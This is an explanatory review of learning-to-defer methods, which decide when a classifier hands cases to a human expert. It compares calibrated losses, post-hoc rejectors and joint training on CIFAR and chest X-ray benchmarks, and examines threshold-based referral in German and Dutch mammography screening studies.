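Verma and Nalisnick describe this problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. For a perfect expert and a classifier that can only guess between two classes, the optimal outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for "refer". A network could easily give "refer" more than 1/2, since giving it nearly everything would lead to the same correct decision. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was 75% accurate on five classes and 20% accurate on the others, the estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded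 1 on 39.4% of test images. Capping these values at 1 left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. Using *p*(refer) itself as the estimate gave a gap of more than 30 points.

A system can refer the right cases even when its estimates of the expert's accuracy are poor, because the decision depends only on which output is highest. The estimates matter when a hospital wants to know the risk of error on a referred case, or to weigh the expert's accuracy against a fee. They also matter when there are several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) analyses a softmax version in which a bad estimate for one expert can distort the estimates for the others.

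The one-versus-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick replaces the single softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each output. Each class output estimates the probability that the case belongs to that class, and the "refer" output estimates the probability that the expert will be right. A logistic function converts each score *g* into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss on a case is the sum of the log losses on these predictions. If the "refer" output is 0.3, it contributes −log 0.3 = 1.20 when the expert was right and −log 0.7 = 0.36 when she was wrong. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the optimal outputs under this loss equal those probabilities.

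This loss is also consistent, and on the same CIFAR-10 test it reduced the gap to 3.01 points. But the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that the method may falter when data are scarce or some classes are very rare, as cancer is in screening. The method also involves little joint training. The questions about the classes don't involve the expert, so the classifier and the estimate of expert accuracy influence each other only through the network layers they share. The result is close to a comparison rule with both estimates in one network.

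*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that giving up softmax was unnecessary. It traced the invalid probability estimates to the symmetry of the earlier losses, which treat "refer" in the same way as the classes. The paper's asymmetric softmax loss is consistent and keeps the estimates between 0 and 1.

### How a referral fee weakens the classifier

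A fee for referral should change only which cases go to the expert. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that it also damages the classifier. When the cross-entropy loss includes a fee *c*, it gains an extra term that gives every class some credit as a possible answer, including the wrong ones. On a case that the expert is certain to get wrong, the optimal output for a class among *K* classes becomes

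(P(*y* | *x*) + *c*) / (1 + *Kc*).

With 100 classes and an image whose true class is certain, the best outputs without a deferral fee are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A fee of 0.1 changes these to 0.10 and about 0.009. The true class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily rank such close outputs in the wrong order.

The researchers confirmed this on CIFAR-100, with a small network as the model and a larger one as the expert. As the fee rose, the small network's accuracy fell even on its training images. The exact loss of Mozannar and Sontag has the extra term only on cases the expert gets wrong, and the one-versus-all loss has the same weakness once it includes a fee. A two-class screening task should suffer much less, because the damage grows with the number of classes. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates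 for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), classifiers can also underfit when a system has several experts, even if the extra experts are redundant.

### Leaving the classifier fixed

Post-hoc methods solve this problem by training the classifier first and accounting for the fee afterwards. They also suit finished models that hospitals buy and large models that would be expensive to retrain. For any fixed classifier, the best rule is to refer a case when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee.

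Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways of approximating this rule. Threshold correction estimates the class probabilities and the expert's probability of error, and refers a case when

1 − (highest class probability) ≥ (expert's error probability) + *c*.

One version of the comparison rule trains a single network to estimate both the class probabilities, using softmax, and the expert's probability of error, using a yes-or-no output. Training leaves out the fee, so changing it requires no retraining. Errors in the estimates carry over to the decisions, but the resulting loss has a proven upper bound. With no fee, if the estimated class probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of 0.02 on average, and the expert's error estimate by 0.03, the system's error rate is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.08 above the best possible.

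Post-hoc rejector training freezes the classifier and trains a new referral score, rather than estimating the model's and the expert's accuracies separately. Training penalizes keeping a case the model gets wrong and referring a case on which the expert errs or charges a fee. The ideal score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, is the expected penalty for keeping the case divided by the sum of the expected penalties for keeping and referring it. If the model errs with probability 0.30, the expert errs with probability 0.10, and the fee is 0.05, the score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67. The case goes to the expert because the score is above one half.

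Which method works better depends on the classifier. In a simulated task with a linear classifier, rejector training beat threshold correction, since a linear model can't estimate class probabilities reliably. On photographs with deeper networks, threshold correction did slightly better. For rejector training, the researchers used a classifier that already took the expert into account, which they had trained by minimising Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy loss with no fee. "Post-hoc" describes when the final referral rule is fitted, and the classifier may have been trained jointly before that.

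*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for a fixed classifier in another way. It defines an "ideal distribution" for each decision-maker, which is a mix of cases chosen so that the decision-maker would do well, with a penalty for moving too far from the real mix. In the standard version, each case receives a weight proportional to e^(−loss/γ), where the loss is the decision-maker's expected loss on the case and γ controls how far the mix may move. The system refers a case when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's is below a cut-off.

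With γ = 0.1, a case on which the model errs with probability 0.30 and the expert with probability 0.10 has a ratio of e^(−2), or about 0.14. If the model's error probability is 0.05 instead, the ratio is e^(0.5), or about 1.65. Both ratios leave out a constant that is the same for every case. The ratio falls as the advantage of referral rises, so a cut-off on one is equivalent to a cut-off on the other, and the ideal rule is the same as before.

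Soen and colleagues learn the rule in a different way. Statisticians can estimate a ratio between two distributions by training a model to tell which of them a case came from, and Soen and colleagues turn this method into a family of losses. In practice they favour a version that reweights cases and labels together, which is easier to compute. This version doesn't reproduce the ideal rule exactly, because it also gives more weight to the labels on which the expert does well. A designer can change the referral rate by moving the cut-off, without retraining. In their experiments the approach was competitive with common methods and was more robust when they corrupted the datasets.

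### When joint training helps

A post-hoc method cannot fix a classifier that used its capacity on the wrong cases. In Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, the classifier can only draw a straight line, and the expert is perfect on the larger group of patients. Suppose the larger group has 600 patients and the smaller one has 400, and compare two possible lines (the figures are invented).

| Line | Right on larger group (600) | Right on smaller group (400) | Model alone | With expert on larger group |
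|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all patients | 450 | 280 | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| Fitted to the smaller group | 300 | 392 | 69.2% | 99.2% |

A designer who trains the classifier alone chooses the line fitted to all patients. With that line fixed, the best referral rule can't do much better than 88%, whereas joint training can find the line and referral rule that together reach 99.2%.

Mozannar and Sontag divide the larger group into two clusters. In one, a complicated curve could separate the diagnoses, but a model would need a great deal of data to learn it. In the other, the images don't contain the answer, and the expert relies on information that the model never receives. Given enough data, a more flexible classifier could therefore take over part of the group, but never all of it.

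Joint training doesn't automatically find the better line. Mozannar and Sontag tested a simplified version of the example in 200 simulations, each with 1,000 training cases and straight-line models. The cross-entropy loss did no better than training the classifier and the expert's predictor separately. Its term −log *p*(*y*) still penalizes the classifier for errors on every patient, including those the expert handles perfectly.

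One method multiplies the classifier's loss term by a weight α on the cases where the expert was right. With α = 0, the classifier learns only from the cases the expert got wrong. At this setting, system accuracy was 6.39 percentage points higher than with separate training (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) and about equal to that of a rule that knew the groups in advance.

This improvement sacrificed consistency, which holds only for α = 1. With α = 0, the probabilities behind the class outputs add up to the expert's error rate, so none of them can exceed it. With unlimited data, the system would refer every case on which the expert is right more than half the time, even if the expert is 60% accurate and the model is 99% accurate. This setting worked in the simulation because the expert was very good on one group and the model could be good on the other. Designers tune α on validation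 data.

Consistency appears to be the wrong standard for models with little capacity. Mozannar and Sontag define an alternative, realizable consistency, which applies when some classifier and referral rule of the chosen type make no errors together. A loss has this property if minimising it produces such a pair. Their multiclass version of the mixture-of-experts loss has it for both linear models and neural networks, although the loss is not consistent in the ordinary sense. It is also not convex, so training may not reach the minimum. Researchers have since designed another realizable-consistent loss, which performs well in tests.

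A flexible network has less to gain from joint training. If it can represent the true class probabilities and has enough data to learn them, it can give the best possible answers without it. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, cites theoretical and experimental work showing that how far separate training falls short of joint training depends on the model's complexity. With limited data, even a large network may not learn the true probabilities. In Mozannar and Sontag's tests on photographs, joint training had its largest advantage when training sets were small. They attribute this to fitting one network instead of two.

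### The data a policy needs

All the single-expert losses with a plain error count use the expert's decision only to determine whether she was right. A record of whether each decision was correct can therefore replace the decision itself, even in a task with a hundred classes. Training also requires the true label, which in medicine may take a biopsy or years of follow-up to establish.

Learning when to refer to a fallible expert appears to need more data than plain rejection. Mozannar and Sontag prove an upper bound on how far a system trained on *n* cases can fall short of the best one of its type, if training minimises the system loss itself. The bound includes the usual terms for the complexity of the classifier and of the referral rule, which shrink as *n* grows, and a further term that shrinks only with the number of cases the expert got wrong. With 10,000 cases and an expert who errs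 on 5% of them, this further term depends on a sample of 250, half the number of her errors. Such terms typically fall with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about six times as large as with all 10,000. It disappears if the expert never errs, which leaves the known bound for rejection at zero cost. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that the additional data are necessary, but it is plausible that they are, because a policy can only learn where an expert fails by seeing her failures.

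Missed cancers are especially rare in screening. If 10,000 exams include 100 cancers and a radiologist finds 87.2% of them, the records contain about 13 missed cancers, which is very few examples for learning which kinds she misses. She would raise far more false alarms, so a policy could learn her pattern of false alarms much sooner.

Most datasets have true labels for many more cases than they have expert decisions. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer et al., 2023) identifies the need for many expert predictions as an obstacle to adopting these methods. Training the classifier and the referral rule separately helps here, because the classifier can learn from every labelled case and only the referral rule needs the expert's decisions. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows that this can lead to better guarantees than joint training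 on only the cases with expert decisions, provided the chosen type of model includes the best possible classifier. Otherwise, joint training can produce a more accurate system, though it is computationally harder.

Another approach is to fill in the missing human decisions. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with about 5,000 photographs for which they simulated an average human annotator, and 50,000 photographs without human answers. They trained a network on the smaller set to predict whether the annotator would be wrong, used its predictions as labels for the larger set, and then trained the full system on both. The system's accuracy was 96.3%, against 95.1% for a comparison method that trained the classifier on the larger set and the model of the annotator on the smaller one. But the system with filled-in labels referred 48% of the photographs and the comparison method only 21%, so part of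 the gain may come from using the human more. The filled-in labels also can't reveal weaknesses in the annotator that don't appear in the smaller set.

Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the decisions of many people, since decision-makers in the same field often share the same tendencies. A hospital could then train a policy on readings from all its radiologists and apply it to one who has just arrived. Pooling gives the policy many more errors to learn from, but it learns how readers fail on average. If one radiologist struggles with dense breasts and her colleagues don't, the pooled data will hide most of that difference.

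## How much do learned policies gain on standard test datasets?

Collecting an expert's past decisions is worth the expense only if the policy learned from them beats a threshold, which doesn't require them. Much of the published evidence doesn't test this. The main baseline in Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments, "Confidence", was a comparison rule rather than a plain threshold, so most of their results show what joint training adds to separate training. Only their chest X-ray test includes a plain threshold.

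### Joint training against a comparison rule

The gain of 6.39 percentage points in the simulation with two patient groups was relative to this comparison rule. The other tests used photographs and tweets. On CIFAR-10, the simulated expert was again always right on some classes and guessed on the rest. On CIFAR-100, the expert was right 94% of the time on the classes within its expertise. To simulate the average annotator in the test with filled-in labels, Mozannar and Sontag drew answers at random from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowd workers' answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. In the tweet test, the system had to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the simulated expert's accuracy depended on the dialect.

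| Test | Joint training | Comparison rule | Referred by joint system | Referred by comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images, expert knows 5 classes | 70.12% | 62.33% | 64% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images, same expert | 93.40% | 92.52% | 29% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100, expert knows 70 classes | 87.58% | 85.15% | 38% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10H, average annotator | 96.29% | 95.09% | 48% | 21% |
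| Tweets, expert weaker on African-American English | 92.91% | 92.42% | similar | similar |

For the largest gain in the table, almost 8 points, the joint system sent the expert more than twice as many images as the comparison rule did. It also chose them better. Calculations from the published accuracies show that the expert would have been right on about 29% of the images the joint system kept, and on about 49% of those the comparison rule kept. So the joint system left the model mostly with images the expert would have got wrong. The figures don't show how much of the gain would remain if the expert had time for only 27% of the images.

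Overconfidence probably explains part of the comparison rule's poor performance. The networks trained until they fitted their training images perfectly, and a network that has memorised 2,000 images tends to have high confidence on new ones too. A rule that compares this confidence with the expert's accuracy then refers too few cases to the expert. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag applied it to the baselines in the chest X-ray test but don't describe doing so for CIFAR-10.

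With all 50,000 training images, the two systems referred almost the same share and the gain fell to 0.88 points. This is the fairest of the CIFAR-10 comparisons. Mozannar and Sontag report an average gain of about 1 point across all the simulated experts, who knew between one and ten classes. Their detailed results give that average for α = 0.5, at which the loss is not consistent. With the consistent loss (α = 1), the average gain is 0.45 points, and joint training did slightly worse than the comparison rule when the expert knew one, eight or nine classes.

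The classifier was also weaker than it needed to be. Networks of this type can reach 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Mozannar and Sontag's reached only 90.47% because they used a smaller network and did not add flipped and cropped copies of the training images (data augmentation). They were open about this choice, which they made because they wanted to compare methods for a given model. But a weaker classifier leaves more errors for an expert to correct, so every referral method has more room to improve accuracy. The stronger network alone would have beaten every system they tested with an expert who knew six classes or fewer.

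On CIFAR-10H, the simulated annotator alone was right 95.22% of the time. The comparison rule, at 95.09%, was no more accurate than sending the annotator every image, but it spared the annotator about four images in five. The joint system was about 1 point more accurate than the annotator but spared only half the images. Which system is better depends on how much the annotator's time is worth.

The two methods nearly tied on tweets. Mozannar and Sontag tried three simulated experts, and joint training beat the other method by 0.14 and 0.49 points with two of them and lost by 0.18 points with the third. The systems differed more in how often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English. A reference system that knew the expert's true accuracy in each dialect did only slightly better than either method. Referral itself raised accuracy from 88.26% for the classifier alone to between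 90% and 94% for the combined systems. One expert was about 90% accurate in both dialects. With that expert, the theory behind Chow's rule implies that a well-chosen plain threshold would have been enough, but Mozannar and Sontag didn't test one.

Another baseline on CIFAR-10 considered only the expert's strengths, whereas a threshold considers only the model's confidence. It learned to recognise the classes the expert knew and referred every image that seemed to belong to them, including those the model would have classified correctly. With an expert who knew five classes, it reached 90.64% accuracy, barely more than the classifier alone. On average, it was 1.94 points behind joint training.

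### All three levels on chest X-rays

CheXpert contains more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, labelled for findings such as fluid around the lungs. Mozannar and Sontag used five findings and treated each as a separate yes-or-no task. They made their simulated expert more accurate on X-rays that showed support devices, reasoning that these patients may have a medical history that the expert knows about.

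This test compared a plain threshold on model confidence, the comparison rule and joint training at the same coverage. For each method, the researchers ranked the test images by how strongly the method favoured referral, then set the cut-off so that the model decided exactly the chosen share. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

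When the expert was right on 100% of X-rays with support devices and 70% of the others, joint training did best and the plain threshold worst. Averaged over all levels of coverage, joint training beat the comparison rule by 0.007 to 0.027, depending on the finding. Its lead over the plain threshold was roughly twice as large, so the comparison rule, which estimates the expert's accuracy, improved on the plain threshold by about as much as joint training improved on the comparison rule. The three methods ranked in the same order when the researchers trained on less data and when they hid the left part of every X-ray.

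When the expert was 70% accurate on every X-ray, the plain threshold and the comparison rule performed equally well, as the theory predicts. Joint training still led, by 0.001 to 0.024 on average. This expert's errors had no pattern to learn, so the lead must have come from something else. Joint training may have improved the classifier on the cases it kept. Tuning may also have helped, because the researchers chose α separately for each finding to maximise the combined system's score on validation images, and the baselines had no comparable setting.

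The plain threshold also had a disadvantage that has little to do with the expert. Most of the findings are uncommon, so the model was very confident whenever it answered "no", and the threshold never referred those images. Of the three methods, the threshold had the highest accuracy on the images it kept, but those images included some findings that the model had confidently missed, which lowered the area under the curve. Two cut-offs based on how harmful each type of error is, as in the screening example with a band from 0.01 to 0.90, would have referred some of the low-scoring images. The experiment therefore understates how well a threshold can work when disease is rare.

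### Recent tests with a plain threshold

In May 2026, Soen and colleagues tested their density-ratio method against a plain confidence threshold and three other learned rules. They used CIFAR-100, PathMNIST (images of colon tissue in nine classes) and DermaMNIST (images of skin lesions in seven classes). The "expert" was a second, usually larger network. They trained and froze both networks, then compared accuracy at equal referral rates from 5% to 75%.

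On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. The researchers also damaged the training data, in some tests by giving random labels to the images of certain classes and in others by removing most of the images of the rarer classes. In both kinds of test, their density-ratio method was consistently better than the threshold.

However, Soen and colleagues trained the learned rules on a separate set of images with clean labels, which gave the rules information that the threshold lacked. Clean labels can show that the model is overconfident about a class whose training labels were random. A designer could use the same images to set a different threshold for each predicted class, as Fumera and colleagues proposed, without any data about the expert. Some of the gap may therefore come from correcting the model's confidence, and comparing the learned rules with class-specific thresholds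 would show how much.

This objection doesn't apply to the tests with a specialist, because there the first network had clean training data. On DermaMNIST, the specialist network trained on all the images of melanomas and moles but only 20% of the images of other lesions. The threshold did extremely badly, probably for the same reason it did with Jitkrittum and colleagues' dog specialist.

Learned rules failed too. One, which trains a second stage on top of the finished classifier, did as badly as the threshold on DermaMNIST. Another, which predicts the difference between the model's and the expert's chance of being right, beat the density-ratio method on DermaMNIST, though its results varied more between runs. It failed on PathMNIST when the expert specialised in tumour-related tissue, and Soen and colleagues suggest that it overfitted. So a plain threshold is risky when the expert is a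 specialist, but a learned policy isn't necessarily safer.

The inputs to these learned rules were also limited to the entropy of the model's probabilities, its ten highest probabilities and the class it predicted. The rules never received the image, so they could learn that the specialist is accurate on moles but not that it is less accurate on blurred photographs. Richer inputs might have produced larger gains on clean data, at the risk of more overfitting.

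*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found no advantage for a learned rule in a test on text. A small language model judged what the evidence in a text shows, and a larger one, Gemma 4 31B-it, served as the second decision-maker. The small model was right on 92.69% of prompts and the larger one on 87.52%. Referring the 10% of prompts with the lowest confidence raised accuracy to 93.35%, while referring half of all prompts lowered it to 87.68%.

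The researchers fitted a learned rule on validation data, compared it with the threshold at four referral rates fixed in advance, and detected no difference at any rate. The uncertainty intervals all fell between a loss of 0.48 points and a gain of 0.41, which rules out even a moderate advantage for either method. A rule that always chose whichever of the two models was right could have reached 95.73%, so there was room for improvement, but the learned rule couldn't predict where the larger model would help.

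The same work shows that referring cases by a threshold can lower accuracy when the second decision-maker is weaker. For a version of the small model trained on more data, referring 10% of the prompts to Gemma lowered accuracy from 94.09% to 92.94%. A designer could detect this problem by comparing the accuracy of the model and the expert on a modest sample of uncertain cases, and then refer fewer cases or none.

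A system can also beat both the model and the expert without a trained policy. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each case instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set may miss the true answer. A stricter limit produces larger sets, and the system then refers more cases. With intermediate limits, the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone. Papers on learned policies often report that their system beats both, but a simple uncertainty rule might have done the same.

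A threshold can also lose to a learned policy because of how the researchers set it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used three simulated experts based on the CIFAR-10H answers, with added noise that reduced their accuracy to about 44%. The baseline kept an image if the model's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise referred it to one of the experts at random. The learned method was more accurate and had a lower total cost. But with experts who are right 44% of the time and a small fee per referral, the threshold should be near 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 refers some images on which the model is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen expert. Choosing the expert at random reduces the baseline's accuracy further, so the result is weak evidence about thresholds for a single expert.

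### Simulated experts and recorded human decisions

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes the early benchmarks for learning to defer as small collections of images paired with simulated experts or simple referral costs, and says that existing benchmarks neglect the variation between human readers. Simulation is cheap, and researchers know the simulated expert's true accuracy on every case. But simulated experts often have far more uneven skills than people do.

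The simulated CIFAR-10 expert is right on 100% of images in some classes and 10% in others, while the accuracy of the crowd workers behind CIFAR-10H ranges only from about 91% on the hardest class to about 98% on the easiest. If the model's confidence on an image is 0.80, referring it to the simulated expert either gains 20 points or loses 70, depending on the class. Referring it to a crowd worker is better for every class, so a threshold makes the same decision as a policy that knows each class's accuracy. If crowd workers' accuracy depends only on the class, such a policy can improve on a threshold only for images with a confidence between about 0.91 and 0.98, and never by more than 7 points on any of them. A large gain with the simulated expert therefore doesn't imply a noticeable gain with crowd workers.

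Simulated skills are also unusually easy for a policy to detect, because they follow the classes the model already predicts or a support device visible on the X-ray. A doctor's advantage may instead come from information the model doesn't have. Nalisnick and colleagues simulated this with HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. One of their simulated humans saw the image and the patient's age, sex and lesion location, and another saw only the age, sex and location. They used these simulated humans to study how to combine human and model answers, not to test referral. The same design would be a harder test for a learned policy, which would have to predict the expert's accuracy without the details the expert relied on.

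Recorded human answers remove some of these problems. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* tested several learned policies on CIFAR-10H, whose answers come from about 2,700 crowd workers. The paper reports that a policy trained with a loss that separates the training of the classifier from that of the referral rule kept about 52% of the images for the model and was much more accurate than either the model or the annotators alone. Another learned policy reached about 95.0% accuracy, which would have looked like a successful division of work without the coverage figures, but all of it came from the annotators.

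Even CIFAR-10H cannot be used to measure what a policy gains from learning one person's habits, because drawing each answer at random from about fifty workers creates an annotator with the crowd's average habits. If one worker often mistakes deer for horses and another mistakes cats for dogs, the simulated annotator makes both mistakes, each less often than the worker who is prone to it. Random sampling therefore reduces the individual differences that a learned policy could use, whereas the CIFAR-10 expert exaggerates them. A fair test of a policy for one radiologist needs many readings by that radiologist and a comparison with a well-set threshold at the same referral rate.

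## How have threshold rules performed in cancer screening?

Breast screening programmes have records of the decisions radiologists made in ordinary practice, along with biopsies and later screening rounds that establish who had cancer. Most benchmarks lack this data. Researchers can use it to calculate what would have happened if a model had decided some of the exams.

The simplest rule clears the exams least likely to show cancer and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested it on 2,652 exams, 653 of them with cancer, from nine earlier studies involving 101 radiologists. An AI system scored each exam from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. Clearing exams with a score of 5 or lower cut the number left to read by 47% but removed 7% of the true positives. Clearing only those with a score of 1 or 2 cut the number by 17% and removed 1% of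 the true positives.

If the model clears some exams without a radiologist and radiologists read the rest as before, screening can only detect fewer cancers. To make up for the loss, the model must also be able to recall women whose cancers a radiologist would miss.

### Two cut-offs on German records

Leibig and colleagues gave their rule two cut-offs. They assembled 1,193,197 exams of 453,104 women who attended eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. Six sites supplied the exams for training the model, setting the cut-offs (the validation exams) and running an internal test with 1,670 cancers and 19,997 normal exams. No woman appeared in more than one of these sets. The other two sites supplied an external test with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. Because the researchers had collected extra suspicious exams, they weighted the results to match the real screening population.

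The researchers set the lower cut-off so that the rule wrongly cleared 3% of the cancers in the validation exams, and the upper one so that it wrongly flagged 2% of the normal exams. They chose this pair because, of those they tried, it raised the combined system's sensitivity the most without lowering its specificity below the radiologists'.

| | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | External sensitivity | External specificity |
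|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 85.7% | 93.4% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.2% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model with referral | 89.7% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model correctly cleared 60.7% of the exams in the internal test and 63.0% in the external test. Its coverage is slightly higher because it also decides the exams it flags as suspicious. If it flags about 2% of healthy women in the external test too, its coverage there is roughly 65%.

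Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 (an invented figure) have a cancer that the programme can find. At the external rates, the combination would find about 16 more of these cancers than one radiologist working alone and raise nearly 1,000 fewer false alarms. The radiologist would read about 35,000 of the 100,000 exams.

The model can help despite being less accurate than a radiologist overall, because its errors are concentrated among the exams it refers. On the external exams it was confident about, it outperformed the radiologists, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all external exams. Referral would therefore have worsened results on the confident exams as a group but improved them on the rest, which makes a threshold worthwhile. Comparing two large groups can't show whether some exams in each belonged in the other.

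Other cut-offs trade missed cancers against false alarms and workload. These are some of the results on the external exams:

| Validation cancers above the lower cut-off | Validation normals below the upper cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
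| 99% | 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

With the first pair, the model clears almost three quarters of the exams, and sensitivity is not significantly different from a radiologist's. With the last pair, the system's sensitivity is 6.1 percentage points higher than a radiologist's, but its false-alarm rate is also 2.4 points higher. The best pair depends on the costs of errors and readings, as in the formula for the referral band.

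On the external exams, the combination also found 4.9 percentage points more of the in-situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) and 2.5 points more of the invasive ones. Its sensitivity didn't fall significantly in any subgroup the researchers examined, whereas the model alone did worse than radiologists in several.

### What the German comparison leaves out

The comparison is with one of the programme's two readers, so the combination's 89.8% is the sensitivity of a single reader relative to double reading. If the other radiologist still read every exam, she would see the cancers that the model had cleared.

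Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would remove more than half of all readings, but they leave the effects to future research. Using it for both readers would add a risk. A second reading helps because two radiologists often miss different cancers, but the model would give both readers the same answer, so neither would see a cancer that scored below its lower cut-off. On the validation exams, 3% of the cancers that double reading had found scored below that cut-off.

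The records also contain no interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled exam. Without these cases, nobody can tell whether the model would have flagged any of the cancers that both radiologists missed, or how the system's true sensitivity compares with that of double reading.

Vara, which developed the software, funded the study and helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the paper. Several authors worked for Vara, but the others controlled the data. The external test offers some protection against over-optimistic results because the researchers set the cut-offs using exams from other sites.

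### A separate uncertainty measure on Dutch records

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands added uncertainty as a second output of the model, alongside the cancer score. They tested it on 41,469 exams of 15,522 women from a screening unit in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The Radiological Society of North America, which published the study in its journal *Radiology*, describes the test in its announcement *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, so in this test the model could get credit for detecting cancers that the radiologists had missed.

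*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes how the model looks for suspicious regions in the images, estimates how likely each one is to be malignant, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. The researchers measured uncertainty only in the malignancy estimates. They considered detection a minor source of error because the detector misses few suspicious regions.

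The rule uses two thresholds, one for uncertainty and one for the cancer score. If uncertainty is above the first threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual, whatever its cancer score. Otherwise, the model decides alone and recalls the woman if her cancer score is above the second threshold. Using half of the women, the researchers looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

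The study compared eight uncertainty measures. Some used repeated runs of the network with Monte Carlo dropout, and others used the model's probability directly. The measures differed in whether they covered all suspicious regions or only the most suspicious one. Three of the eight allowed the model to decide some exams while still meeting the conditions on detection and recall.

The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. With this measure, 61.9% of the exams in the test half went to double reading and the model decided the other 38.1%. The system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for double reading of every exam, and it recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

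*Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, also found little benefit in measuring disagreement between runs. Verboom and colleagues ran a network repeatedly with random layers skipped. They compared the variance of its outputs with the entropy of the average output as measures of uncertainty on 6,477 suspicious regions. At the radiologists' specificity, the network's sensitivity was 92.1% on all the regions. It was 96.9% on the half with the lowest variance and 97.1% on the half with the lowest entropy.

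### Why the Dutch rule saved so much reading

The Dutch and German rules are more similar than the term "uncertainty quantification" suggests. With only two possible answers, the Dutch threshold on entropy amounts to a band of probabilities around 50%, much like the band in the German rule. The Dutch band is symmetrical, however, and applies to the most suspicious region instead of the whole exam.

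RSNA published examples of the hybrid rule's decisions. Two women with invasive cancers had exam scores of 40 and 44 out of 100, and a system that relied on the model alone would have cleared both. Their entropies of 0.86 and 0.98 counted as uncertain, so the hybrid rule referred them to radiologists, who had recalled both. A third woman had an in-situ cancer in the milk ducts, but the rule would have cleared her because her score was 30 and her entropy of 0.57 counted as certain. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid rule would have missed through a confident decision. The case was also difficult for radiologists, as the first saw nothing abnormal, the second thought it suspicious, and she was recalled after arbitration.

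*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the model alone had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as double reading, more than twice the radiologists' recall rate. The paper also describes a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent only the exams with the highest cancer scores to double reading. This rule had to send 91.1% of exams to radiologists to match the performance of double reading, compared with 61.9% for the entropy rule.

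The comparison changes both the uncertainty measure and the decisions the model can make, so this difference can't be attributed to the uncertainty measure alone. The entropy rule lets the model recall women on its own, while the other rule only lets it clear them. A rule that only clears women cannot compensate for the cancers it dismisses, so it must keep its cut-off very low. A fairer test would give that rule an upper cut-off on the cancer score too, as in the German study. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the saving needed a separate uncertainty measure.

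There is stronger evidence that the model performed better on the exams it decided. The area under its ROC curve was 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. At the same specificity as double reading, the model was less sensitive than the radiologists on the uncertain exams. On the certain exams, its sensitivity was 85.4% and theirs was 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in Germany, referral therefore helped on the uncertain exams and gained little on the others. However, the test half contained only about 180 cancers, too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy on the exams that the model decided.

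All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the figures would probably differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam. Radiologists may also save less than 38% of their reading time, because the 38% reduction counts exams and the ones left to radiologists may take longer than average to read.

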